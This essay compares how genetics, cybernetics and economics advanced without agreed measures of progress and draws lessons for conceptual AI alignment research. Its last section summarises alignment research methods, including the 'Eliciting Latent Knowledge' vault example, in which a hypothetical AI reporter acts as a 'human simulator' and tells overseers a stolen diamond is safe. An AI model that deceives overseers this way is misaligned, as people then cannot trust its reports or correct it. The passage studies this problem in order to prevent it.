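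## How did early economics proceed without an agreed measure?

Economists have always had market prices to work with, but at several points they have not agreed on what to measure or what a measurement could show. David Ricardo spent the last eight years of his life looking for a measure of value that would not itself vary, without finding one. In the 1870s other economists built a theory that did not need one. By the 1940s economists had much better statistics but still disagreed about how to use them.

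### Ricardo's problem

Ricardo, an English stockbroker turned economist, thought the main problem in economics was how a country's output is divided among landlords, capitalists and labourers. In 1815 he published an essay on the profits of farming that hardly needed a measure of value. Piero Sraffa's *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy* reconstructs the reasoning, which doesn't appear in any of Ricardo's surviving papers. A farm's capital and its product both consist of corn, so the rate of profit is a ratio of corn to corn. A farmer who uses 100 quarters of corn and harvests 110 has made 10%, whatever the price of corn.

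Thomas Malthus, Ricardo's friend and constant opponent, objected that nobody's product consists of exactly the same goods as their capital. Labourers also need shoes and candles. To subtract a mix of goods from a harvest, one has to express both in a common unit. "I know I shall be soon stopped by the word price", Ricardo wrote that December, after starting a larger book.

In that book, *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo argued that competing producers exchange goods roughly in proportion to the labour needed to make them, including the labour that went into the tools. The trouble with this rule is time. Suppose two goods each take the same labour, which costs $w$ in wages, but one is ready for sale after one year and the other after two. If capitalists everywhere earn a rate of profit $r$, the prices are

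$$p_1 = w(1+r), \qquad p_2 = w(1+r)^2, \qquad \frac{p_2}{p_1} = 1+r$$

At a profit rate of 10%, the slow good costs 1.10 times as much as the quick one. If wages rise and profits fall to 5%, it costs only 1.05 times as much, although each good still takes the same labour as before. In Ricardo's example, cloth made with a durable machine sells for £6,050 and a farmer's corn sells for £5,500. When profits fall from 10% to 9%, the price of the cloth drops to £5,995.

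This matters for the division of output because the total itself now seems to change. Take an economy that makes one unit of each good:

| Profit rate | Total output, measured in the quick good | Total output, measured in the slow good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.10 | 1.91 |
| 5% | 2.05 | 1.95 |

The economy makes the same two goods in both rows, but its output has shrunk by one measure and grown by the other. Working out how much the capitalists lost to the labourers therefore requires knowing which measure is right.

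Ricardo replied partly that the error was small. He thought profits could not fall far enough to move relative prices by more than 6% or 7%, whereas a new machine could easily cut the labour in a product by a fifth. In the third edition of his *Principles* (1821), he admitted that no commodity could be a perfect measure and proposed to treat gold as if producing it took an average mixture of labour and machinery. Sraffa points out that the total value of all goods, measured in such a standard, would stay the same when wages changed, because price rises for some goods would offset falls for others.

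Ricardo's standard changed between editions. In the first edition it was in effect a year's labour without machinery, which he regarded as an extreme case. In his unfinished last paper, he treated a year's labour as the average. Some historians read these changes as a retreat from the labour theory under criticism. Sraffa thinks the theory barely changed, and he seems to be right about the main rule. But Ricardo told a friend in 1820 that he sometimes felt like admitting two causes of value instead of one.

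Adam Smith and his followers had taught that higher wages raise all prices. While searching for a measure of value, Ricardo found, after a fortnight of puzzling over figures, that higher wages lower the prices of goods that take a long time or a lot of machinery to produce, relative to other goods. This follows directly from the ratio $1+r$, and the result holds whether or not a perfect measure of value exists.

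### An argument about shrimps

Malthus wanted a different measure from Ricardo, who counted the labour that had gone into a good. In *The Measure of Value Stated and Illustrated* (1823), Malthus said that he used to share the prevailing opinion that no standard could be found. He now proposed the amount of labour a good *commands*, meaning how many days of work its owner could hire by selling it.

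Ricardo and Malthus had a good deal of common ground. In a letter of 3 August 1823, Ricardo listed what he believed they agreed on: a measure must itself have value, it should be invariable, and whoever proposes one must give a good reason for choosing it. The two friends then made a serious attempt to find flaws in each other's proposals.

Malthus makes his best case in *Malthus to Ricardo*, a letter written later that month. One person spends ten days' labour gathering shrimps on the shore, and another spends the same gathering gold there but must keep it for a year before selling. If profits are 10%, the gold will command eleven days' labour and the shrimps ten. Labour commanded therefore includes the profit as well as the work, whereas Ricardo's measure, the labour put in, is ten days for both.

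Ricardo raised several objections to Malthus's use of labour commanded as a measure of value. Suppose a piece of cloth takes 20 days to make in India and commands 30 days' labour there, while in England it takes 25 days and commands 29. Malthus had to call the cloth dearer in India, although it was easier to make there. Ricardo thought it more natural to say that Indian labour was cheap. He also asked what happens to the value of labour when labourers immigrate and wages fall. Malthus first conceded that it would change, which meant labour could not be an invariable measure, and then withdrew the concession. Ricardo concluded that Malthus had defined the value of labour as invariable and had never proved it. This objection seems decisive, because the shrimp example shows that labour commanded can compare two goods on the same day, but not that a day's labour is worth the same in two different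 years.

Ricardo complained that he and Malthus had "both failed". As a compromise, he proposed choosing whichever measure suited the greatest number of goods, and said he would accept Malthus's if people made most things by labour alone. This brought the choice closer to a question of fact, but they kept arguing from invented examples, and Ricardo died that September.

The criteria they agreed on exposed faults in both proposals but couldn't settle which was better, because no commodity met the criteria. In 1960 Sraffa constructed a composite commodity that solves part of the problem, for an economy whose methods of production stay fixed while wages and profits change. By then most economists had long since stopped looking for such a measure.

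### One more loaf

Three economists working separately arrived at much the same idea, that the value of a good depends on the use people would make of one more unit of it. William Stanley Jevons in England and Carl Menger in Austria published their main works in 1871, and Léon Walras, a Frenchman in Lausanne, followed in 1874.

Marginal utility, the benefit of one more unit of a good, explained why water exchanges for almost nothing though it is far more useful than gold, an old puzzle that Ricardo had noted. People who already have plenty of water gain little from another bucket, however badly they need the first, while gold is scarce enough that another ounce is still worth a lot to them. Marginal utility also explained the value of the rare statues and fine wines that Ricardo had excluded from his rule that labour determines value.

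To see what the idea lets an economist calculate, suppose a buyer gets the following satisfaction from each successive unit of two goods:

| Unit | Loaf of bread | Packet of tea |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 7 |
| Second | 8 | 5 |
| Third | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 |
| Fifth | 2 | 0 |

With £6 to spend and everything at £1, the buyer does best with four loaves and two packets. If tea goes up to £2, a first packet still gives 3.5 per pound, more than a fifth loaf, but a second gives only 2.5, less than the fourth loaf. The buyer now takes four loaves and one packet. In general, when goods can be divided finely, a buyer who purchases both has spent the money well if

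$$\frac{MU_{\text{bread}}}{p_{\text{bread}}} = \frac{MU_{\text{tea}}}{p_{\text{tea}}}$$

where $MU$ is the satisfaction from one more unit and $p$ is the price. The same reasoning says how many workers a firm should hire (as many as add at least their wage to its revenue) and roughly how a tax will change what people buy. Ricardo had already reasoned like this about land, where rent depended on the worst field that farmers found worth cultivating.

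Nobody could observe the satisfaction numbers in the table, such as the 10 and the 7, but doubling them all would not change what the buyer purchased. Later economists showed that only the buyer's ranking of different baskets of goods matters. The economists who used such tables also lacked an agreed measure, in their case of satisfaction, but this did much less harm because their predictions didn't depend on the unit.

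Menger's follower Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued that cost could not be the ultimate explanation of value. According to an editor's note to Ricardo's letters, he reasoned that if a coat gets its value from the cost of cloth and labour, something must give value to those too. Tracing value back this way leads either to things nobody produced, such as land, or round in a circle. This is a good objection to cost as a complete explanation, but it does not show that cost is irrelevant. Alfred Marshall, whose 1890 textbook trained a generation of English economists, compared asking whether utility or cost governs value to asking which blade of a pair of scissors cuts the paper.

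Economists after Ricardo stopped looking for absolute value, paid less attention to how population and capital grow over the long run, and turned the division of output among classes into a question about the prices of labour, land and machines. This was only partly a matter of recognising a confused question and dropping it, which Laudan would count as progress. In 1823, in a letter to a friend about a rival theory of value, Ricardo asked how anyone could tell that two capitals made up of different things were equal. The same difficulty came back in the 1950s and 1960s, when economists in Cambridge, England, used it against standard theories of profit. Their chief opponent, Paul Samuelson, conceded an important part of the argument in 1966.

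### Menger and Schmoller

Meanwhile, many economists at German universities distrusted this kind of theory. Their leader, Gustav Schmoller, wanted detailed histories of guilds, towns, taxes and industries before general laws. Menger attacked this approach in an 1883 book on method. Schmoller reviewed the book harshly, and Menger replied in 1884 with a furious pamphlet. Schmoller sent his copy back and reported in print that he had done so.

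Menger held that economics could have exact laws about simplified cases, such as people who pursue only their economic interest and make no mistakes. He thought checking such laws against everyday experience made no more sense than checking geometry by measuring real objects. Schmoller accepted arguments that rested on evidence about how particular people in particular institutions had behaved, and he thought Menger's simplified people left out most of what needed explaining. Still, Menger thought history was useful for understanding particular events, and Schmoller expected to use deduction once enough material had been gathered.

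It is hard to say what could have ended the dispute. Menger had declared that a historical counterexample would not count against an exact law. Schmoller had set no date by which the histories should yield general laws, so their absence could not count against him either. Weldon and Bateson, by contrast, both treated the results of crossing mice as relevant to their dispute. Menger and Schmoller were also answering different questions, so a theory of price and a history of the Strasbourg weavers could both be correct.

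Menger and Schmoller could both carry on without settling their dispute over method, because each had students and influence over academic appointments. Schmoller had much more influence in Germany, where Menger's followers found it hard to get professorships. Marginal theory still spread in Austria, Britain and the United States, where students could learn it from a textbook and apply it to a new tax or tariff. Economic historians and sociologists took up the historical work. It also influenced American economists, many of whom had studied in Germany. Some of them later collected statistics on a scale that Schmoller could not have managed.

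### Cycles that never die away

Those statistics showed that business booms and slumps kept recurring. Boumans and Herfeld, in *Progress in Economics* (2022), describe how the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen tried to explain them in the 1930s. Tinbergen separated the mathematical form of a theory from its economic interpretation. The form alone determines what movements are possible, so an economist could look for equations that produce waves and then ask whether they made economic sense.

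Samuelson's small version of 1939 shows how this works. Income $Y$ in one period depends on income in the previous two:

$$Y_t = 1 + a(1+b)\,Y_{t-1} - ab\,Y_{t-2}$$

Here $a$ is the share of income that people spend and $b$ is how strongly firms' investment responds to changes in spending. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, income that starts at 0 and rises to 1 then goes to 2, 2.5, 2.5, 2.25, 2 and 1.875, and gradually settles at 2. With the same $a$ and $b = 2$, income cycles around 2 forever, because a permanent cycle requires $ab$ to be exactly 1. The cycles die away at $b = 1.9$ and grow without limit at $b = 2.1$.

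Tinbergen's conditions for a lasting wave required the same sort of coincidence, and the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch objected that no measured quantity ever exactly equals a given number. He proposed instead an economy in which waves always die away but random shocks keep starting them again, like a rocking horse that someone kicks now and then. The Russian statistician Eugen Slutzky had gone further in 1927. He took random digits from a government lottery loan and added them up in overlapping groups of ten. Neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits, so they move together, and the result rises and falls in waves. Part of one such series closely resembled an index of English business cycles between 1855 and 1877. Since random numbers could produce such waves, the existence of waves was poor evidence for any particular mechanism.

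### Keynes's seventy translators

The League of Nations asked Tinbergen to test theories of the business cycle against data, and he published the results in 1939. In the first volume, he explained investment as a weighted sum of quantities such as profits and interest rates, and chose the weights that best fitted past figures.

In a scathing 1939 review in the *Economic Journal*, John Maynard Keynes criticised Jan Tinbergen's use of statistics to estimate the weight of each cause of changes in investment. Keynes argued that the method could give sensible weights only if the economist already had a complete list of the important causes, could measure all of them, and knew that they did not influence one another. If business confidence matters but nobody has measured it, the method attributes its effect to profits or another cause on the list. The weights also had to stay the same over time,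 which Keynes doubted. Tinbergen replied in 1940 that omitted causes did little harm if they were small and unrelated to the ones he included. He did not claim that statistics could prove a theory, only that they could count against one, for example if a cause that was supposed to raise investment turned out to lower it.

Keynes suggested two tests. One was to split the period into shorter ones and see whether the weights stayed roughly the same. The other came from the legend of the seventy translators of the Greek Bible, who worked in separate rooms and produced identical texts. Keynes asked whether seventy economists, working separately with the same statistics, would also produce identical results. Both tests were feasible and would have been more informative than another exchange of letters.

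Keynes ended by calling Tinbergen's method "statistical alchemy", but he added that Newton had dabbled in alchemy, so Tinbergen should carry on. He was generous to judge the method worth pursuing, since he thought its results were worth very little.

Tinbergen's method became ordinary practice. In *The Econometric Analysis of Business Cycles*, Stock credits Tinbergen's models with shaping the study of business cycles ever since, and notes that they already treated cycles as the result of shocks spreading through the economy. Students now learn Keynes's objections as standard problems with standard partial remedies.

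### What prices and quantities can't show

One of these problems is worse than the rest because more data does not help. Suppose buyers of wheat want $100 - 2p$ tons at a price $p$, and farmers supply $10 + p$. The market settles where these are equal, at a price of 30 and a quantity of 40. An economist sees only that point, not the two lines that cross there. In some years buyers want 30 tons more at every price, and in some years farmers supply 30 more:

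| What has changed | Price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 40 |
| Demand up by 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Supply up by 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Both up by 30 | 30 | 70 |

The first two rows lie on the supply line, where quantity rises by 1 when the price rises by 1. The first and third lie on the demand line, where quantity falls by 2 for the same price rise. A straight line fitted to all four points has quantity falling by 0.5, which describes neither the buyers nor the farmers. A thousand more years of similar data would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise.

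The identification problem is the difficulty of separating supply from demand when both affect prices and quantities. Economists can separate them if they know of something that shifts one but not the other. Rain on the wheat fields probably changes how much farmers can supply but not how much bread people want, so changes in price and quantity that follow the rain trace out demand. The assumption that rain affects only supply has to be justified by an argument about farmers and bread, because the price and quantity data can't establish it.

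### Measurement without theory

In 1946 Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private institute in New York, published *Measuring Business Cycles*. They went through hundreds of statistical series, marked the peaks and troughs, divided each cycle into nine stages, and averaged the data for each stage. They tried not to commit to any theory of why cycles occur.

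Tjalling Koopmans reviewed Burns and Mitchell's book in 1947 under the title "Measurement Without Theory". He belonged to the Cowles Commission, a research group in Chicago that had worked out much of the mathematics of identification. Koopmans argued that Burns and Mitchell could not choose which series to collect without some theory of what mattered. A government also couldn't use their averages to predict the effect of changing a tax, since that depends on how buyers and sellers behave, and an average over many cycles mixes the two, just as the 0.5 does. They also couldn't say which of their patterns were due to chance, because they had no model of it.

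Rutledge Vining replied in 1949 that Koopmans was describing how to test hypotheses, while Burns and Mitchell were still looking for hypotheses worth testing. Koopmans wanted all analysis to start from a theory of how individual consumers and firms behave. Vining thought this theory was much too limited for that purpose, and suspected that whole economies might have regularities that nobody would find by starting from individuals.

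Koopmans was right about policy, as the wheat example shows, but Vining was right that the Cowles group had not yet shown that its own theories were any good. In 1951 Carl Christ, who had worked with the group, tested one of its models on 1948 data that had not been used to build it. For many of the quantities, the model did no better than assuming that 1948 would be like 1947. Either side could have accepted this test, and the result counted against the Cowles group, even though it had the better arguments.

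Both methods survived. The National Bureau still decides when American recessions officially begin and end, and economists still learn the Cowles treatment of identification, although in 1980 Christopher Sims called many of the assumptions used to achieve it "incredible". In *Business Cycles*, Markevych and Rojas-Bernal list the parts of the early work that have lasted, including the Bureau's descriptions of cycles and the division into shocks and the economy's response to them. Their list omits theories of regular cycles without random shocks.

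### Paradigms, programmes and templates

Philosophers' accounts of progress reached economics in the late 1960s. In 1969 the historian A. W. Coats asked whether economics had had revolutions in Kuhn's sense. He thought one paradigm, the idea that markets tend towards equilibrium, had dominated the subject for almost all of its history, and that Keynes's work of the 1930s came closest to overthrowing it. Mark Blaug argued in 1975 that Lakatos's account fitted economics better. Marginal theory took decades to catch on, which does not look much like a revolution, and rival programmes coexisted. Lakatos's account allows for both, but it also requires confirmed predictions of new facts, and economists had trouble agreeing on examples. Most participants at a 1989 conference on Lakatos were dismissive of his ideas, which surprised Blaug.

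In the 1870s, the marginalists changed what economists took value to be, which was more than a better technique for answering Ricardo's question. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Robert Lucas, an influential late twentieth-century economist, that there had been no paradigm shifts since Smith and Ricardo. Boumans and Herfeld quote him as saying that progress in economics has been "entirely technical": better mathematics, data and computing.

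Boumans and Herfeld apply Shan's account instead. For them, model-based economics progresses when economists reuse a "model template", a mathematical form together with a general picture of the thing it describes, to define and solve new problems. A simple template is the Cobb-Douglas function,

$$f(x, y) = A\,x^{a}\,y^{1-a}$$

which its inventors used to relate output to labour and capital. Doubling both inputs doubles the output, and 1% more of $x$ alone gives about $a$% more. Economists can read these properties straight off the formula, and they have since used it for consumption and much else. In the case of business cycles, Boumans and Herfeld argue that progress stalled when economists stopped picturing the economy as something that generates its own waves, and resumed when they had equations for a stable economy disturbed from outside. The order of events was less tidy than this suggests.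 Frisch published his model with shocks in 1933, two years before Tinbergen's general survey of the older kind.

Some economists keep old models when they get new ones. *Multiple routes to progress in model based economics* argues that adding models can also be progress if it improves explanations or predictions. For instance, economists kept both Augustin Cournot's model of competition between a few firms (1838), which suits industries that must fix their output in advance, and Joseph Bertrand's (1883), which suits industries that can set a price and quickly produce enough to meet demand. A field that keeps its old models needs some way to tell when a new one adds nothing.

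Boumans and Herfeld's account explains well why some mathematical ideas organised so much research. But like other accounts based on usefulness, it has trouble with a template that people find useful for studying something that doesn't exist. In 1925 the American economist Irving Fisher doubted that there was a business cycle. Business rises above its average and falls below it, he wrote, but so does a gambler's luck, and nobody speaks of "the Monte Carlo cycle". Few economists listened at the time. Boumans and Herfeld report that his view has predominated since the 1980s. Counting the problems economists solved with Tinbergen's equations in the intervening decades would not show whether Fisher was right.

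## What can these three histories teach, and what can they not?

Geneticists, cyberneticians and economists all worked for years without an agreed measure of progress, but rivals within some of these fields had more in common than rivals within others, and their disputes ended differently.

| | Genetics | Cybernetics | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardsticks | Biometricians: accurate predictions of the average offspring. Mendelians: one mechanism that connects scattered facts | Analogies across disciplines, working machines or theorems, depending on the person | Ricardo and Malthus: a measure of value that never varies. Menger: exact laws about simplified people. Schmoller: detailed histories |
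| What rivals could agree on | The results of crosses mattered | Whether a proof was valid | What a measure of value should be like; later, whether a model predicted new data |
| What opponents could reuse | Pure-bred stocks, gene maps, correlations between relatives | Shannon's codes, the simplified nerve cell, models of feedback | Marginal reasoning, statistics on business cycles, methods for separating supply from demand |
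| Time to agreement | About 13 years to a working method, 18 to a theory that reconciled the two sides | Never, as a field | About 50 years to drop the search for a measure of value; disputes about method continued |
| What the field lost | Attention to the environment's effect on inherited characters | Its independent existence | Interest in long-run growth and in how classes divide output |

Researchers in all three fields began work before agreeing on fundamentals. Morgan's students could map genes, and economists could predict purchases, while larger questions stayed open. In both fields, a newcomer could learn a short procedure whose answer a sceptic could check. Cybernetics had procedures like this too, but no single one that most of its members used.

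In these histories, the best sign that a result is valuable seems to be that opponents use it. Followers may adopt an idea out of loyalty or because it was their supervisor's, but an opponent who uses it probably needs it. Economists who accept Koopmans's criticism of the National Bureau's methods still use its recession dates.

Cybernetics complicates this, because the field declined even though engineers and neuroscientists took up its best results. Someone who funded it in 1950 should have been delighted if they wanted useful ideas, but not if they hoped to found a discipline.

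Reuse can also mislead. Mendel's paper went almost unused for 34 years, and Yule's argument of 1902 changed nobody's work, while Conant and Ashby's theorem, whose title overstates the result, became widely cited. A funder who looked only at reuse would therefore miss some good work and pay for some bad work, and we can't estimate how often from three histories.

### Working back from success

Most fields that people write histories of are ones that succeeded, which makes it hard to learn from them what causes success. Leverage Research, a non-profit institute, has this difficulty in its programme on early-stage science, which looks for methods that could help new or stagnating fields. The programme's introductory paper describes three cases:

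- In 1780 Luigi Galvani announced that dissected frogs' legs, hung on iron hooks, twitched when he touched them with metal. He thought the legs generated electricity. Alessandro Volta suspected the metals, but had no instrument sensitive enough to check, so he used his tongue. Some pairs of metals gave the bitter taste that he knew a charge could cause. He went on to build the first battery.
- Galileo showed his telescope to a group of learned men in Bologna in 1610. None of them could see any moons around Jupiter, although his own notes record all four on the second night.
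- Joseph Black, whose experiments appeared in 1756, found that a mineral called magnesia alba lost weight when he heated it. He put this down to an escaping gas, now called carbon dioxide. He later detected the gas in people's breath by leaving rags soaked in limewater in the ceiling duct of a church.

In each case, researchers had little accepted theory, used crude or unfamiliar instruments, and disagreed with one another, and some of their mistaken ideas helped. Leverage suspects that early science has different methods from those of large groups with precise instruments and a shared theory.

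Leverage chooses cases by starting from a field that now works well and tracing it back to its founding discoveries. It reasons, sensibly, that it is hard to tell whether early research was effective, and that a field's later success is the safest evidence that it was. A draft history and FAQ from Leverage Research (2023) lists five completed case studies, all on electricity, out of thirteen planned for that subject. Studies of astronomy, chemistry and other successful sciences are supposed to follow.

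Choosing cases because they turned out well is called selection on success. It leaves out half of the information needed to learn whether a trait $t$, such as improvised instruments, makes success more likely:

$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid t)}{P(\text{failure}\mid t)} = \frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})}\times\frac{P(t\mid\text{success})}{P(t\mid\text{failure})}$$

Suppose that 20 of 100 new fields succeed, and that 18 of those 20 used improvised instruments. If 72 of the 80 failures used them too, a field with improvised instruments has a 20% chance of success (18 in 90), the same as any other field. If only 8 of the failures used them, the chance is 69% (18 in 26). Someone who studies only the successes will see 18 out of 20 in both cases.

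Leverage's own account of early astronomy includes a failure that looks much like Galileo's success. In 1643 Antonius Rheita announced new moons around Jupiter and Saturn. Like Galileo, he had a new telescope and colleagues who couldn't see what he saw. Rheita said this was because only his telescope was powerful enough. Four years later Hevelius convinced astronomers that the supposed moons were background stars.

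Leverage also suggests that many social sciences have struggled because researchers and funders copied the methods of mature sciences. Case studies from electricity can't test this claim, because it is about failure. Comparing social sciences that copied physics with some that didn't would help.

Including cybernetics alongside genetics and economics helps a little, but one failed field is a very small comparison group. Cybernetics differed from genetics in its subject, its equipment and its dependence on a few famous people, and historians can't run an experiment to find out which of these differences mattered. Fields that failed sooner probably left less for historians to study.

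A better approach is to list everything that looked promising at some date and follow all of it forward. *Making Our Own Luck* describes a model of early signs of scientific breakthroughs. Like Leverage, its developers began with successes, in this case 21 breakthroughs chosen in advance. They then used the model to find every early signal from 1994 to 1997, and could trace 17 of the 18 forward to a breakthrough. The model could have raised many false alarms, so this was a real test. But the test doesn't show how many breakthroughs gave no signal. The model also relies on a surge of interest among scientists, so it would have missed Mendel in 1866. Some of the breakthroughs later won major prizes, which made them easier to recognise than successes in conceptual research would be.

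One could test researchers' own judgement in a similar way. *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* proposes finding out what researchers thought, years earlier, of old results that people now consider progress. The test should also include results that researchers once praised and have since forgotten, because otherwise it too would cover only successes.

### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was, once one knows what happened. It is especially strong with ideas, because they are much easier to understand than to invent. In the comments on *My Number 1 Epistemology Book Recommendation* (Shimi, 2024), one reader notes that people familiar with evolution find it hard to see why Darwin needed years to work it out. Another comment quotes a history of fluid mechanics on the French mathematician Poisson, whose calculations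 about waves look needlessly laborious to a modern physicist. A few years earlier, Joseph Fourier had published a shortcut that now seems obvious, but Poisson knew it only as algebra, without the intuitions that physicists have since taken from optics and acoustics.

Readers of the three histories know about later discoveries that the people in them could not have known about. Weldon can look obstructive to someone who knows about DNA, and Ricardo's search for a measure of value can look like eight wasted years to someone who knows about marginal utility. To judge their choices fairly, a reader has to ask what a well-informed colleague could have told them at the time. Malthus, for example, was well informed and told Ricardo to use a different measure.

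Many historians distrust simple lessons from the past for broader reasons. Matthew Jordan, a doctoral student at Princeton, describes in Asterisk how James Conant, a chemist and president of Harvard, commissioned case histories of discoveries after the Second World War. Conant thought that young sciences were simple enough for any citizen to follow, and that studying them would give people a feel for how science works. Jordan thinks the project failed, partly because studying the history of chemistry didn't make people better chemists, policy-makers or citizens, and partly because past science was no simpler than today's.

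Jordan's example is the bicycle. A historian can start from the modern machine and trace its ancestors, which gives a neat line of improvements, or start in the late nineteenth century and ask which vehicles people then might have called bicycles. Sporting cyclists wanted big wheels for speed, elderly riders wanted to sit near the ground, and women wanted machines that didn't catch their dresses. People shared no single measure of a good bicycle, and most of the designs led nowhere, so a history that leaves out the dead ends leaves out most of the choices people faced.

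The way these histories were chosen is a strong reason not to draw recipes for success from them, but a single case can still refute a general rule. Genetics shows that a field can make progress before its researchers agree on fundamentals, and cybernetics shows that useful results are not enough to keep a field alive, so funders should not assume otherwise. Neither case can be used to estimate how likely a new field is to turn out like genetics.

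### Is alignment a young science or an engineering project?

These comparisons assume that alignment resembles a young science. A commenter on Shimi's post thinks people interested in AI safety have overrated the idea of pre-paradigmatic science and would learn more from complex engineering projects such as the Apollo programme.

The commenter also argues that Kuhn's account has little systematic evidence beyond the examples in his book, and would be more impressed by a study that defined terms such as "normal science" precisely and checked them against data since the 1960s. David Chapman, in *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* (2019), adds that Kuhn reused a handful of atypical examples, and that molecular biology works too differently from fundamental physics for one theory to cover both. In a related debate, the philosopher Vasso Kindi argues in *The Role of Evidence in Judging Kuhn's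 Model* (2015) that Kuhn was not proposing an empirical hypothesis that needs such support. If Kindi is right, people can still use Kuhn's vocabulary to describe alignment, but not his model to predict that the field will mature once it finds a paradigm.

The commenter also finds that the word "pre-paradigmatic" often causes misunderstanding. *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* similarly complains that most people who use the word don't seem to have read Kuhn. A speaker can easily avoid the problem by saying instead that a field lacks a shared theory, a model solution or an agreed test, since a field may lack only one of these.

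The commenter's most interesting argument is that AI safety aims to produce an artefact, a superintelligent system that is good for humanity. Physicists without a shared framework may disagree about what counts as an explanation, but the commenter thinks people in AI safety agree much more about the goal and are mainly confused about how to reach it.

That seems right about the final goal but less so about the steps towards it. Apollo's engineers could test an engine on a stand and calculate an orbit with reliable physics, and everyone would know whether the astronauts had come home. Thomas Kwa, an AI researcher then at the evaluation group METR, wrote that the difficulty of alignment is still unknown, and that people can't yet say precisely what would count as good work on it. Two people can want the same safe system and still disagree about whether a theorem about agents brings it any closer.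 The comparison with engineering works best when tests would reveal a failure, which by definition they often wouldn't in conceptual research.

Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor shows another limit of the engineering comparison. Reviewers who judged it by its accuracy alone would have missed the idea that came out of it, which was to explain purpose as feedback.

The commenter also doubts that theories of AI agents will be as elegant as physics, and expects something more like biology, where much of the work remains after people understand the general picture. Adam Shimi has a similar view. In a post for Conjecture, an AI safety company, he complains that Popper and Kuhn looked for a few rules that would apply to every science. Physicists fitting a function to data often guess a simple one, such as a constant or an exponential, and are often right, but the same guess would usually be wrong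 for a social process or an advanced machine-learning task. Shimi concludes that a research strategy that works in one field may fail in another, and he wants a catalogue of strategies and the conditions under which each one works. A reader of the post replies in Kuhn's defense that Kuhn allowed for rival paradigms before a field matures, and says alignment is at that stage.

Shimi's argument counts against the engineering comparison as much as against Kuhn, because Apollo was also a single project with unusually favourable conditions, including physics that engineers already trusted. Alignment researchers would gain more from borrowing a particular practice, and checking that alignment meets the conditions it needs, than from deciding which kind of field alignment is.

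### What is different about alignment

Alignment researchers may have a deadline. In February 2026, Kwa published a forecast that AI systems will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Early geneticists took about 18 years to reconcile Mendel's work with that of the biometricians, three times as long as the forecast allows, and the delay harmed nobody. If the forecast is roughly right, alignment researchers can't rely on someone rediscovering a neglected paper after 34 years, as happened with Mendel's.

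Errors could also do far more harm. If Morgan misread a cross, he lost a bottle of flies. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AI system with a slightly less than even chance of killing over a billion people, because he thinks the hard part is to avoid killing everyone. Many researchers are much less pessimistic. A mistaken paper about agency does no harm by itself, and the field can tolerate many of them. It becomes dangerous when a developer relies on it to decide that a system is safe, so that decision may require stronger evidence than the decision to pursue a line of research.

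The object of study in alignment is also changing. Fruit flies in 1918 were the same animals as in 1910, so an old gene map stayed useful. But Kwa wrote after a machine-learning conference in 2024 that there was little research on goal-directed AI agents because they did not exist yet, and expected ones good enough to study within one to three years. The commenter on Shimi's post had given the lack of agents as another reason why Kuhn's account did not fit alignment. Such agents now exist, so that reason mostly no longer applies.

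Of the three histories, economics is the closest to alignment in this respect. Keynes doubted that the relative importance of the causes of investment would stay the same from one decade to the next, and researchers may likewise learn little about the next generation of AI models from experiments on the current one. Conceptual work may have an advantage here, because a good definition of "agent" need not depend on how a particular model was built. Researchers who proposed such definitions before capable AI agents existed can now check whether the definitions fit real agents.

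## How do conceptual alignment researchers test ideas they cannot run?

Much conceptual alignment research concerns AI systems more capable than any that exist, so nobody can yet test the ideas by observing those systems. Researchers can still look for mistakes in an idea using a few methods, which catch different mistakes. They disagree about how far to trust these methods.

### The diamond in the vault

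Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes his way of working in *My research methodology*. He thinks of a plausible algorithm for training an AI system, then looks for a plausible story in which it produces a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he changes the algorithm or drops it. If he doesn't, he makes the algorithm more specific, because flaws are easier to find in a specific proposal. He hopes to end up with an algorithm for which he can find no such story, but he would also value an argument that every algorithm must fail.

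Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) presented this as a game in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a case in which it fails. The builder must then either argue that the case is implausible or propose something new. They applied this builder-breaker method to a question on Carlsmith's list, how to get a model to report honestly what it knows when people can't check.

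"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a vault guarding a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted videos and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video still looks fine. If the predictor correctly forecasts a video of a fake diamond, its calculations presumably contain the information that the real one is gone. The goal is to train another component, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

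The builder's opening proposal is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people know the right answer, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones. The breaker describes two possible reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. In the easy cases people are right, so both reporters answer every question correctly and training does not favor the honest one. If a theft then leaves the diamond looking safe on camera, the human simulator will report that it is safe.

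The builder's fix is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the videos. Suppose the camera has 100 security flaws and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, but the operator knows what happened. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets some training questions wrong, while the direct translator does not.

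The breaker then describes a reporter that simulates a more careful person who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. It fails only if the AI system uses something no person knows about, such as an obscure physical effect that corrupts a chip's memory. That is exactly the case in which people need an honest reporter.

Better labels are not the builder's only option. Training could also penalise some reporters for how they work, by choosing the reporter $R$ with the lowest

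$$L(R) + \lambda\, C(R)$$

where $L$ is its error on the training questions, $C$ is its complexity and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. If two reporters make the same errors, the simpler one wins. This might favour the direct translator, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. The breaker answers by making the predictor bigger. Suppose the simulator always has a complexity of 1,000, while the translator needs 10 for each layer of concepts between the predictor's way of describing the world and ours. With 20 layers the translator wins by 200 to 1,000, but with 200 layers it loses by 2,000 to 1,000.

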